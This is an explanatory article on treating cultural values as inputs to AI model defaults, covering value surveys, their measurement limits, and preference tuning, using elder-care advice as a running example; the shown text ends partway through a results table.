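# Cultural values as inputs to AI behaviour: measurement, community weighting and their limits

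## What it means to treat cultural values as an input

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A model first learns to predict how text continues, and its developer then trains it further to make its replies useful and acceptable. That further training involves judgements about what counts as good advice, and people in different societies disagree about this. A cultural value is a shared idea of what is good, proper or important that members of a community use to guide and justify conduct. Some researchers and developers now propose collecting these values from the people who hold them and using them to help decide how a model behaves.

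The proposal has four parts. Someone records the judgements of a community, meaning whichever group the exercise sets out to cover. They combine the individual judgements into one result, which requires deciding how much each person or group counts. A developer uses the result to set the model's defaults. The record stays open so that people can inspect it and revise it when it is wrong or out of date. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an account of the company's written rules for its models, describes a default as a starting point that users and businesses can override, or the model's "best guess" when nobody has specified what they want.

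Proponents do not all want the same default. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT, 2026), an organisation that works on conflict and political change, describes chatbots that follow "the predominant values of a user's place and culture" as one use among several. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, define the target as the whole distribution of judgements in a community. If a town splits 60 to 40, everyone there gets the majority's advice on IFIT's description, while Yao and colleagues' definition requires a model to account for the minority view in some way.

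The reason to treat cultural values as an input is that a model has defaults whether or not anyone consults the public, and a few companies now choose them for very large and varied populations. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten personal dilemmas to three chatbots on behalf of imagined users from ten countries. An automated judge rated how far each reply favoured personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.5 out of 5. The judge may share the leanings of the models it graded, as Jeripity Venkata concedes, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, putting the individual's own choice first is a position that many families would dispute.

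### A question about a care home

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to move their mother, who can no longer manage alone, into a care home. They don't mention their country, religion or family circumstances. The model must still decide what to discuss first, such as how to compare care homes, how relatives might share the work of caring for her, or what she wants.

Two communities could reasonably want an AI to open its reply differently. *Formal long-term care, individualisation and filial responsibility* (Kääriäinen, Tanskanen and Danielsbacka, 2024) analysed how some 34,000 survey respondents in 21 European Union countries rated the statement that grown-up children are obliged to look after parents who need long-term care. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average was 2.59 in Finland, 2.60 in the Netherlands and 4.19 in Croatia. A reply that goes straight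 to comparing care homes would probably seem sensible to many Finns but rather cold to many Croatians.

However, only about 21 per cent of the variation was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. In *You will take care of me when I am old*, Hess, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) found that women supported the duty less than men did, and that the gap was wider where more women have paid work. A single Croatian default would therefore misjudge many Croatians, perhaps most often daughters, who tend to be the ones expected to provide care.

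In the European figures, the availability and perceived quality of public care services accounted for about 71 per cent of the difference between countries. This is a correlation, but Kääriäinen and colleagues read it as social pressure easing where good services exist. If they are right, people's survey answers partly reflect the options they have. A default fixed to Croatia's old answers would keep steering families towards home care even if the country later built care homes they were happy to use.

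Two people can also give the same answer for different reasons. *Adaptations to the One-Child Policy*, a survey of Chinese young adults, found that about 71 per cent said they definitely or probably would not use a nursing home, but only 31 per cent thought that sending parents to one went against filial piety, the traditional duty of respect and care towards parents. If the same people answered both questions, at least two in five rejected nursing homes without thinking them unfilial. Other studies suggest further reasons for refusing. Students in the focus groups of *Cross-cultural metathemes of Chinese and Japanese university students' perspective on parental care* spoke of responsibility towards parents and of news reports about mistreatment in homes. Some of the Chinese carers in *‘It Should Be All Hands on Deck’* described an unquestionable obligation, and one who had considered hiring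 help said the patient would not feel at ease with a stranger.

These reasons call for different advice. Someone who fears mistreatment might change their mind after visiting a well-run home, so a chatbot could help by explaining how to check one. That explanation would be irrelevant to someone who thinks the duty belongs to the child. A chatbot cannot tell which reason applies from a record that contains only "no care home".

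### Values, preferences, norms and knowledge

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several things. The care-home case helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the care-home case |
|---|---|---|
| Value | An idea of what is good, proper or important, which applies across many situations | Parents deserve respect and care |
| Preference | A person's choice or ranking among given options, with or without reasons | Picking the reply about home help over the reply about care homes |
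| Norm | An expectation about a particular kind of conduct, which others back with approval or disapproval | Relatives will think badly of a son who moves his mother out |
| Cultural knowledge | Facts about what a community believes, does and makes | Croatians endorse the duty of care more strongly than Finns |

The distinction between values and norms follows Schwartz (2022), *Understanding values*, a summary by the psychologist whose theory underlies many value surveys. Schwartz holds that values "transcend specific actions and situations", whereas norms and attitudes usually concern particular acts. A value on its own therefore rarely settles a case. Respect for parents, for example, is compatible with both keeping a mother at home and paying for excellent professional care. Schwartz also holds that the trade-off among competing values guides what people do, so a developer would need to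 know how a community ranks respect for parents against other values, such as a daughter's independence. John P. Nelson makes the same point about politics in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), arguing that fairness wins universal support as a general idea, while its application to actual cases provokes fierce disagreement.

AI researchers have often substituted preferences for values without saying so. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on making models follow human values. They found that 79 per cent never defined values, while 90 per cent treated values as measurable and 82 per cent used preferences as a proxy for them. Preferences are convenient because a choice between two replies is quick to make and easy to count. But a person may pick a reply because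 it is clearer or better informed, and Yao and colleagues found that only 11.4 per cent of the feedback in one set of value-laden conversations mentioned agreement with values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue more broadly that preferences miss much of what values mean to the people who hold them. They want developers to build models to standards suited to a social role, such as general assistant.

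Knowing a community's values is also different from using them as an input. A model can accurately report what Croatians think about elder care and still advise every Croatian as though they were Finnish. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) lists values and norms as separate topics within culture, and evaluates whether a model can detect that a request depends on culture and then respond with accurate knowledge of the right group. This tests competence, and a model could pass without anyone having decided which community's values its defaults should follow. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), a paper on the Hakka language and culture, warns that a system can retrieve correct cultural facts and still frame them inappropriately.

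A signal is any record of people's judgements used to train, instruct or test a model. It can be a survey average, a vote, a ranking or a written principle. Public deliberation projects, such as the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, produce signals by asking groups of non-experts for input on guidelines for AI.

### Where a signal can enter a model

In preference tuning, people see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to turn those picks into scores, and then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly. Some newer methods adjust the chatbot directly from the picks. In some projects another model does the picking, which Smart and colleagues criticise for removing people from the process. If raters keep choosing the reply that suggests touring care homes over the one that suggests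 asking a brother to help, the chatbot's default shifts towards care homes. This happens without anyone writing a rule about it, so critics of the shift have no specific text to challenge.

A constitution is a written set of principles that a developer uses in training, for instance by having a model grade or rewrite draft replies against the text, and it gives a critic specific sentences to examine. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the content of Anthropic's document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". They generally prefer cultivating the model's judgement to laying down strict rules, and they accept that this makes its behaviour somewhat less predictable. A principle about respect for family obligations would therefore be one consideration among several, and a reader could not deduce from it what the model will tell the adult child. OpenAI's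 Model Spec serves a similar purpose, though OpenAI writes it mainly for human readers and does not describe the training method in it.

Instructions given when a model is used require no retraining. For example, a charity for carers in Zagreb can tell the model behind its service to begin with what families can manage at home, and a user can add that she has two small children and a job. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, so a user's explicit wish overrides a default but never a hard safety rule. But context can have odd effects. When Jeripity Venkata kept the user's stated country fixed and switched the request from English to the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice moved about 0.14 points towards family and community on a five-point scale, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's moved about as far towards the individual.

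A test becomes an input when a developer releases only the versions of a model that pass it, because the test's author then sets part of the model's default behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025), a method for checking models against written rules of behaviour, includes a rule against offending non-Western traditions. Its examples contrast a reply that calls independent living the "modern, correct way" to be an adult with replies that describe multigenerational households as a valued arrangement. *CultureConverse* (2026), a set of simulated conversations for East and Southeast Asia, covers duties to parents, living arrangements and the care of relatives. Neither determines whether a model is released unless a developer sets a pass mark and keeps to it.

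### Measurable and governable

A value is measurable if a repeatable procedure captures the concept its users have in mind. Repeatability is easier to achieve than construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a procedure for this from the social sciences. Researchers start with a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument that fits the definition, apply it, and then question whether the results mean what they seem to mean. For elder care, the broad idea might be respect for parents, and the definition might be a belief that adult children owe their parents long-term care. The instrument is then a statement rated on a five-point scale, and the result for Finland is 2.59.

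That number is good for comparing countries but less good for choosing a chatbot's opening advice, because the statement concerns what children in general ought to do. Kääriäinen and colleagues warn that it may not capture people's own willingness to provide care. Wallach and colleagues recommend that researchers recheck an instrument's validity for each new use, and the move from sociology to chatbot defaults is a large one. Jeripity Venkata's audit contains an example of a mismatch. It included a dilemma about an eldest child with ageing parents, but measured local values with a survey item it labels "obedience", which is quite different from care. Loose measurement is common in model testing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 tests in which more than half relied on a contested definition or on none. An essay from the National University of Singapore (NUS) goes further and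 objects that right-or-wrong scoring ignores the complexity of culture, however careful the scorer.

An input is governable if it has a known owner, there is a way to change it, and people can trace how a change affects behaviour. The published constitutions do reasonably well on ownership and change. Anyone at OpenAI can propose an edit to the Model Spec, a group drawn from several departments approves the final text, and the company takes public feedback. Anthropic says who led the writing of its constitution and expects to revise it. Tracing the effect is harder. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because training can teach behaviour that contradicts it. The company has published a set of test scenarios to track the gap. Without such tests, it would be hard to tell whether an edit to the text had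 changed the models' behaviour.

An input can have one property and lack the other. The European survey item is repeatable and public, and its limits are well understood. But no procedure connects it to any chatbot, so a change of opinion in Croatia doesn't affect the replies, and a Croatian who objects to them has nobody to show the survey to. The *SpecEval* rule on non-Western traditions is the opposite. A developer who adopted it could edit it and test the result within a day, but the rule isn't based on any measurement of what a community thinks, and it gives no guidance when a mother and daughter from the same tradition disagree about the care home. An input's known owner also doesn't have to be the community itself. The Hakka paper points out that participation can expand without giving communities authority over how others represent them or reuse what they contributed. A company could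 accurately record a community's views on elder care, publish the record, revise it every year and trace its effect on every reply, and still give the people who supplied the views no power to correct or withdraw them.

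## Scoring cultures with value surveys

The European figures on filial duty came from a single question. Researchers who want to describe a whole culture usually combine many questions into a few scores. AI researchers have mostly borrowed instruments that social scientists built long before chatbots. The best known are Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, and the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey.

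### Scores for people and scores for countries

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz argues that people in all cultures recognise ten values: conformity, tradition, benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power and security. The European Social Survey measures them indirectly. According to documentation from GESIS, a German social science institute, interviewers describe 21 imaginary people, such as someone who tries to follow the customs handed down by their religion or family. Respondents rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them.

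A person's score for a value is the average of their two or three ratings for it, reversed so that a higher number means greater importance. Researchers then usually centre the scores by subtracting the person's average rating across all 21 portraits. If a woman scores 5 on tradition and 6 on self-direction, and her overall average is 4.5, her centred scores are 0.5 and 1.5. Her brother, who rates everything a point lower, has the same centred scores. Borg and Bardi note that Schwartz justifies this correction by his point about trade-offs between values.

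Hofstede's scores apply only to countries. He started with more than 100,000 questionnaires that IBM had collected from employees in 40 countries. In *The concept of culture*, he recalls struggling when he first tried to analyse the answers across individuals. He found the patterns he was looking for when he compared country averages instead, and he named four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance, individualism versus collectivism, and masculinity versus femininity.

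Only a group can have a power distance score, because Hofstede's formula uses the percentages of employees who gave certain answers. He began with 135 and subtracted 25 times the average answer to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, where 1 means very often and 5 very seldom. He then added the percentage who described their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and subtracted the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them.

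### From ten questions to a point on a map

The World Values Survey has run in waves since the early 1980s, and the latest wave had more than 1,000 respondents in each country. Inglehart and Welzel's map uses ten of the survey's questions. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a thesis on evaluating AI, reproduces the survey association's loadings for these questions. A loading is roughly the correlation between a question and an axis of the map.

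| Question | Answer that moves a country up or to the right | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| **Vertical axis: traditional to secular-rational** | | |
| Importance of God | Less important | 0.70 |
| Abortion | More often justifiable | 0.61 |
| Qualities to teach a child | Independence and determination over obedience and religion | 0.61 |
| National pride | Less proud | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority in future | A bad thing | 0.51 |
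| **Horizontal axis: survival to self-expression** | | |
| Priorities for the country | Self-expression and quality of life over economic and physical security | 0.59 |
| Happiness | Happier | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality | More often justifiable | 0.58 |
| Petitions | Has signed one | 0.54 |
| Trust | Most people can be trusted | 0.44 |

To build the map, a researcher averages each country's answers to each question. The questions have different scales, so the researcher then standardises each country's average by subtracting the average across all countries and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the countries spread. For example, if a country averages 8 out of 10 on the importance of God, and the average across all countries is 7 with a standard deviation of 2, the country's standardised score is 0.5.

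Each country now has ten comparable numbers, and principal component analysis reduces them to two. The method finds the weighted sum of the ten that varies most across countries, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. A rotation turns the two axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them. Finally, the researcher rescales the results to match the published map:

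x = 1.81 × (first component) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (second component) − 0.01

A country that scores 1 on the first component and 0 on the second therefore sits at (2.19, −0.01).

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) follows this order. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) ran the component analysis on individuals' answers and then averaged by country. The order determines whether the two axes summarise variation among people or among countries. In Tao and colleagues' analysis, the axes account for 39 per cent of the variation among people. Inglehart and Welzel (2010), in *Changing Mass Priorities*, report that they account for more than 70 per cent of the variation among countries. The map summarises differences between countries far better because averaging cancels out much of the variation within each country.

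### What a country's point says about a citizen

Inglehart and Welzel write that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map, but they also find that nationality predicts these attitudes better than income, education, region or sex does. Both can be true because the best single predictor may still leave most of the variation unexplained, as country did for views on the duty to care for parents. Researchers can show this spread by plotting respondents as well as countries. The University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps* describes pairs of maps, one showing the countries and the other showing a single country's respondents scattered around their average.

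The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals. In the classic example, which the sociologist William Robinson gave in 1950, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were on average less literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Inglehart and Welzel accept Robinson's point but argue that it doesn't count against national averages themselves, since economists average incomes in the same way. That seems right, but a chatbot would commit the fallacy if it treated the Croatian average as the opinion of a particular Croatian user.

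A country's point on the map also contains less local information than it might seem to. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, predicted countries' positions from national income per head, the share of the workforce in industry or services, years under communist rule, and a constant for the broad cultural zone. Together these explained 82 per cent of the variance. A developer who sets a default from the map is therefore relying largely on how rich a country is and which religious or political tradition shaped it.

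The care home case raises a more basic difficulty. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the horizontal axis as a measure of how far people plan their lives independently of kinship obligations, but none of the ten questions mentions looking after a parent. Two countries could sit at the same point and disagree about care homes. Survey profiles are also weak predictors of people's judgements in concrete cases. The same announcement calls the general drift towards secular and self-expression values an "emancipatory moral progression". Someone who thinks a daughter should look after her mother herself might reasonably object to a scale whose makers regard the other end as progress.

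### Adapting a model to a profile

The easiest way to use these scores is to tell a model whose values to adopt. Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-4o from 2024, to answer the ten questions as an average human, and then as someone born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They measured the straight-line distance on the map between the model's answers and the country's. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57 and reduced the distance for 71 per cent of countries. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

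Newer models are better at reproducing a country's survey answers. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) put the same questions about 40 countries to one recent model from each of four developers (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8). They asked for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, so that responses could reflect disagreement within a country. When no country was named, the models' answers lay 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey position. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24. (These units differ from those of Tao and colleagues; here the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map.) Accuracy varied by country, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

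The models were worse at tracking changes in a country's values. When the prompt gave no year, their answers for a country best matched a survey that was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Adding the year of the latest survey made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 per cent of the movement. A developer who relies on a country's name is therefore using outdated values, and users will have no way of noticing.

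Giving a model the survey results directly avoids relying on what it remembers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) builds descriptions of imaginary respondents from the Inglehart–Welzel framework. Developers can also train on the answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure using the World Values Survey's seventh wave, which has 93,728 respondents in 64 countries. The researchers give a model a demographic persona, compare the spread of its answers with that of real respondents, and fine-tune it (train it further) on the personas where the gap is widest. They chose a survey question on which countries differ as much as possible. This makes gaps easy to see, but success on that question is a poor guide to success on the many questions where countries differ less.

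The training target matters as much as the source of the data. If half a country rates abortion 1 out of 10 and the other half rates it 10, a model trained on the average learns 5.5, a view nobody holds. Training on the full spread of answers avoids this and is closer to the target that Yao and colleagues defined. Losing variety is a real risk, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) treats cultural alignment and diversity as a trade-off. Anyone who pools countries must also decide whether populous ones count for more, which is a form of community weighting even though it looks like data preparation. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which uses the European Social Survey, deliberately omits population weights so that large countries do not drive the results.

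Even if a model reproduces survey answers perfectly, that shows only that it can answer surveys, so its advice to the adult child needs a separate test.

### Whether the numbers compare across countries

Suppose a survey's Croatian phrase for "look after" suggested nursing a parent yourself, while the Finnish one also covered arranging professional help. A Finn and a Croat with the same sense of duty would then give different ratings, and part of the gap between their countries would come from the translation. An instrument has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group. Researchers test for this in stages, asking first whether the same questions belong together in each country, then whether each question is equally strongly tied to the underlying value, and then whether people who hold the value equally strongly give the same answer on average. Comparing country averages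 requires all three.

Survey organisers try to prevent the problem. The notes for translators of Schwartz's portraits explain, for example, that to "care for" people means to actively promote their well-being. But the surveys are not translated into every language. The European Social Survey translates its questionnaire into any language that at least 5 per cent of a country's population speak as a first language. For the World Values Survey the threshold is 15 per cent, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). A linguistic minority that makes up a tenth of a country may therefore have to answer the World Values Survey in a language other than its own.

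GESIS reports a test of Schwartz's scale on 54,673 people in 29 countries. Its analysts first fitted a model that let the strength of the link between each portrait and its value vary by country, then one that kept each link equal across countries. If the portraits worked differently from country to country, the second model should have fitted much worse. The comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, fell from 0.892 to 0.884. Researchers commonly accept a drop of up to 0.01, so the scale passed the test.

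It passed only the second stage, however. The analysts let each country have its own baseline for every portrait, so the result supports comparing how values relate to one another, such as whether people who prize tradition also prize security. A higher average for tradition in one country does not necessarily mean that people there are more attached to it. The overall fit is also just under the 0.90 that many researchers treat as a minimum. In Germany, the correlation between achievement and power was 0.98, which makes it doubtful that the 21 portraits separate ten values.

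Welzel's index of emancipative values, which is closely related to the self-expression axis, has fared worse. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, recounts the dispute. The sociologist Boris Sokolov found that the index lacks invariance across countries and cultural zones, except for the part on personal choices such as abortion and divorce. Welzel rejects strict invariance as too demanding. One argument for his position is that national scores fit other facts well. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, self-expression values correlate at 0.81 with national income per head and at 0.85 with a measure of effective democracy. Bart Meuleman and colleagues answer that ignoring failures of invariance distorts conclusions.

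Welzel has the better case on whether richer countries tend to be more self-expressive, because the pattern is so strong that errors in individual countries need not hide it. But a developer setting a default for Jordan relies on Jordan's score, and a good correlation across 90 countries doesn't show that this score is right.

People's habits in using rating scales can distort survey scores even when everyone understands the words. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the midpoint of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily gave high scores. A moderate average may therefore reflect moderate opinions or a reluctance to use the ends of the scale. According to *GYROval*, response bias of this general kind accounts for 9 to 16 per cent of the variance in human answers and over 80 per cent of the variance in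 language models' answers.

Centring, the correction Schwartz recommends, adjusts for people who rate everything high but not for people who avoid extremes. If one respondent rates two values 6 and 2, and another with the same priorities rates them 5 and 3, subtracting each person's average leaves 2 and −2 for the first and 1 and −1 for the second. The cautious respondent still appears to have weaker priorities. Lee raises the opposite worry, that centring may remove true differences, since some people may hold all their values more strongly than others do. Lee's alternative is best–worst scaling, in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists and so have no rating scale to use differently. The map already contains questions of this type, such as the one about which qualities children should learn.

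### Hofstede's critics

In 2002 the management scholar Brendan McSweeney questioned whether Hofstede had measured nations at all. He pointed out that fewer than 200 IBM employees had answered in 15 of the 40 countries, and that the first survey in Pakistan covered 37 employees. He doubted that staff of one American company could represent a whole population. He also argued that Hofstede had assumed, rather than discovered, that each nation has a single uniform culture.

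Hofstede replied the same year that he had only tried to describe differences between cultures, not whole cultures. For that purpose, he said, employees doing similar jobs in the same firm were an advantage because they were unusually well matched. His scores also agreed with many kinds of outside data. He conceded that surveys should not be the only method and that nations are imperfect units, though usually the only ones available.

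The matching argument works if IBM hired the same sort of person everywhere, which is hard to believe for 1970, when a job with an American computer company must have been rarer in Karachi than in Chicago. The outside data are a stronger defence, but later work supports only some of the dimensions. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2018) used new data gathered with the help of the Hofstede Center itself. He kept individualism against collectivism, but concluded that uncertainty avoidance and masculinity–femininity were apparently artefacts of the IBM data. A developer who wrote "high uncertainty avoidance" into a chatbot's instructions would be relying on one of the weakest parts of Hofstede's model.

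### Broad differences and slow change

Despite these faults, the surveys are hard to beat at showing roughly where countries stand relative to one another. The World Values Survey and its European counterpart agree closely with other programmes that used different samples. Inglehart and Welzel found that, across 22 societies, the values surveys' figures for the share of people who never or practically never attend religious services differed from the European Social Survey's by 3.5 percentage points on average, about the size of ordinary sampling error. Countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.92 and 0.95 from one wave to the next. Translation errors and habits in using response scales also persist, so they could produce this stability, but scores that mostly reflected them would be unlikely to track income and democracy so well.

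Repeating the same questions also shows how values change over time. *Are Scores on Hofstede's Dimensions of National Culture Stable over Time?* used World Values Survey answers to rebuild Hofstede's dimensions for two birth cohorts. The later generation was more individualistic and scored lower on power distance, while the differences between countries stayed much the same. Comparing a country with its own past is safer than comparing it with other countries, because the wording of the questions and most of people's answering habits stay the same.

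A survey gives a developer information that a model cannot yet supply from memory. Daryani and colleagues identified six countries whose values had moved in one direction and then turned back: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Across these six countries, four models reproduced the reversal in only four of 24 cases. But for 20 of the 40 countries, the survey's three or four waves over about two decades were too few to establish what kind of path the country had taken. A default based on the survey could follow a change that took a generation, but would probably miss one that took five years.

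## Learning values from choices between answers

The European survey question about filial duty concerns grown-up children in general, so a developer has to guess what the answers imply for a chatbot's advice. Preference tuning avoids that guess by asking people to compare the chatbot's replies. Suppose a daughter asks about care for her mother and the model drafts two replies. Reply A explains how to compare care homes, and reply B suggests asking her brother to share the work at home. A rater picks one, and the training record consists of the request, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

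### From a choice to a score

Developers usually turn such records into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths imperfectly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If the two replies have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that someone prefers A is

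P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

With a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, the probability is 0.73.

The reward model, itself a language model, learns to output these scores. For each recorded choice, the training program calculates a loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the rater chose. Here the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total loss. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.73. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is good in any absolute sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy rather than a measuring device.

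Suppose that 100 raters compare the two replies and 70 pick A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters leaned slightly towards A, or if 70 firmly believed in care homes and 30 firmly believed in family care, so it doesn't show whether a community is divided or mildly undecided. Pooling the choices also gives more influence to people who label more pairs, which weights communities unintentionally.

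When the developer then tunes the chatbot towards high scores, a penalty limits how far it moves from its original behaviour. In theory, the best result multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and a larger β means a stronger penalty. If the chatbot started out giving A and B equally often, it would give A 70 per cent of the time with β at 1, but almost 99 per cent of the time with β at 0.2. A 70–30 split among raters can therefore become near-uniform advice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model, is designed to reach the same result.

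### What the label leaves out

Unlike a survey answer, a choice between replies concerns an actual reply to an actual request. But like a survey answer, it omits the rater's reason, which might be that professionals give better care or that her own brother lives abroad. It also omits how strongly she felt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties and reduces every quality of a reply to one number. A rater who dislikes both replies still has to pick one. Raters also work under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and may reward a confident reply that is wrong.

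PRISM, an earlier dataset, recorded much more. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI should behave. They then started conversations, some about things that mattered to them or that divided their community. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

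With such data, a researcher can tell whether a rater gave the two care-home replies 90 and 85 or 90 and 5. Each rating is also linked to an anonymised profile, so the researcher can look up what the rater wrote about family. But one person may give a reply 90 where another who likes it equally gives it 70, and Kirk and colleagues accept that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

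The survey also suggests that people's choices may have little to do with their values. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their values at only 54, and they disagreed widely about it. Their survey ratings correlated only weakly with what they later said had decided their choices. Yao and colleagues' finding that so few people explained their preferences by values also comes from PRISM. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared PRISM's survey answers with the reasons that raters gave for particular choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Words related to fairness appeared in 11.5 per cent of the PRISM answers and 0.7 per cent of the HelpSteer2 reasons. The raters and tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is plausible that people think about fairness when asked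 for principles and about accuracy when comparing two replies.

### People varied more than the models did

A rater can only choose among the replies on offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested how much this matters. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or with talking to one's mother, and each person saw 20 of them.

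For each request, participants picked one of four replies. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to vary along a single dimension of values, usually one of the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. For the traditional to secular-rational axis, for example, they offered a traditional reply (scored 0), a secular-rational one (1) and a balanced one (0.5). They then averaged each person's scores. They also had 21 models, the newest from early 2025, answer the same requests freely. An automated judge compared each answer with the balanced reply.

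In every country, people's scores spread widely around the middle. The models' English answers fell almost entirely at the secular-rational and self-expression ends, a region that contained only 41 per cent of the people's scores. The models' answers varied somewhat more in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models' answers moved towards traditional and survival values.

The 41 per cent figure should be read with care because it excludes every case in which someone chose the default Llama reply. Americans chose it 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Random picking would give 25 per cent, so the default was popular in all five countries, though much less so in India. Excluding these choices also leaves few answers for calculating each person's score. If the requests were split equally between the two axes, an American's score on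 each would come from about three choices on average. Some of the spread among people must therefore be due to chance, whereas the models' scores average over many more answers.

The gap is still real, because it also appears in a measure that doesn't depend on people's scores. When the researchers drew four answers from the same model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time and a survival-oriented one 30 per cent of the time. The models are now old, but the chatbots in Jeripity Venkata's 2026 audit also leaned towards personal autonomy.

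The differences lay mostly within countries. The two axes hardly separated countries on these requests, even though Inglehart and Welzel designed them to do so. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the requests were ordinary and non-political. A developer who used the map to set different defaults for Brazil and France would probably miss most of the differences in what people want for wedding toasts, though perhaps not for care homes.

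### Why similar replies hide disagreement

If a model drafts four replies to the daughter and all four compare care homes, a rater who thinks the family should provide the care can only pick the kindest reply. The reward model then learns that kindness scores well but learns nothing about family care. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between replies' scores, so a value that all the replies share equally cancels out, and adding more raters won't reveal what people think of it.

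Zhang and colleagues tested this with PRISM's opening messages and three sets of candidate replies. The first set came from one Llama model, sampled four times. The second was PRISM's original replies from 21 models. For the third, the researchers asked one Llama model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each reply makes similar ones less likely. An automated judge then picked the reply that best fitted a target value, and the researchers trained models on those picks. The table shows results for a small Llama model tuned with DPO. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat its original version at expressing the target value, and 50 means no change.

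| Target value | One model, usual sampling | 21 models (PRISM) | One model, deliberately different replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49 | 56 | 81 |
| Secular-rational | 53 | 53 | 70 |
| Survival | 51 | 62 | 81 |
| Self-expression | 68 | 63 | 96 |

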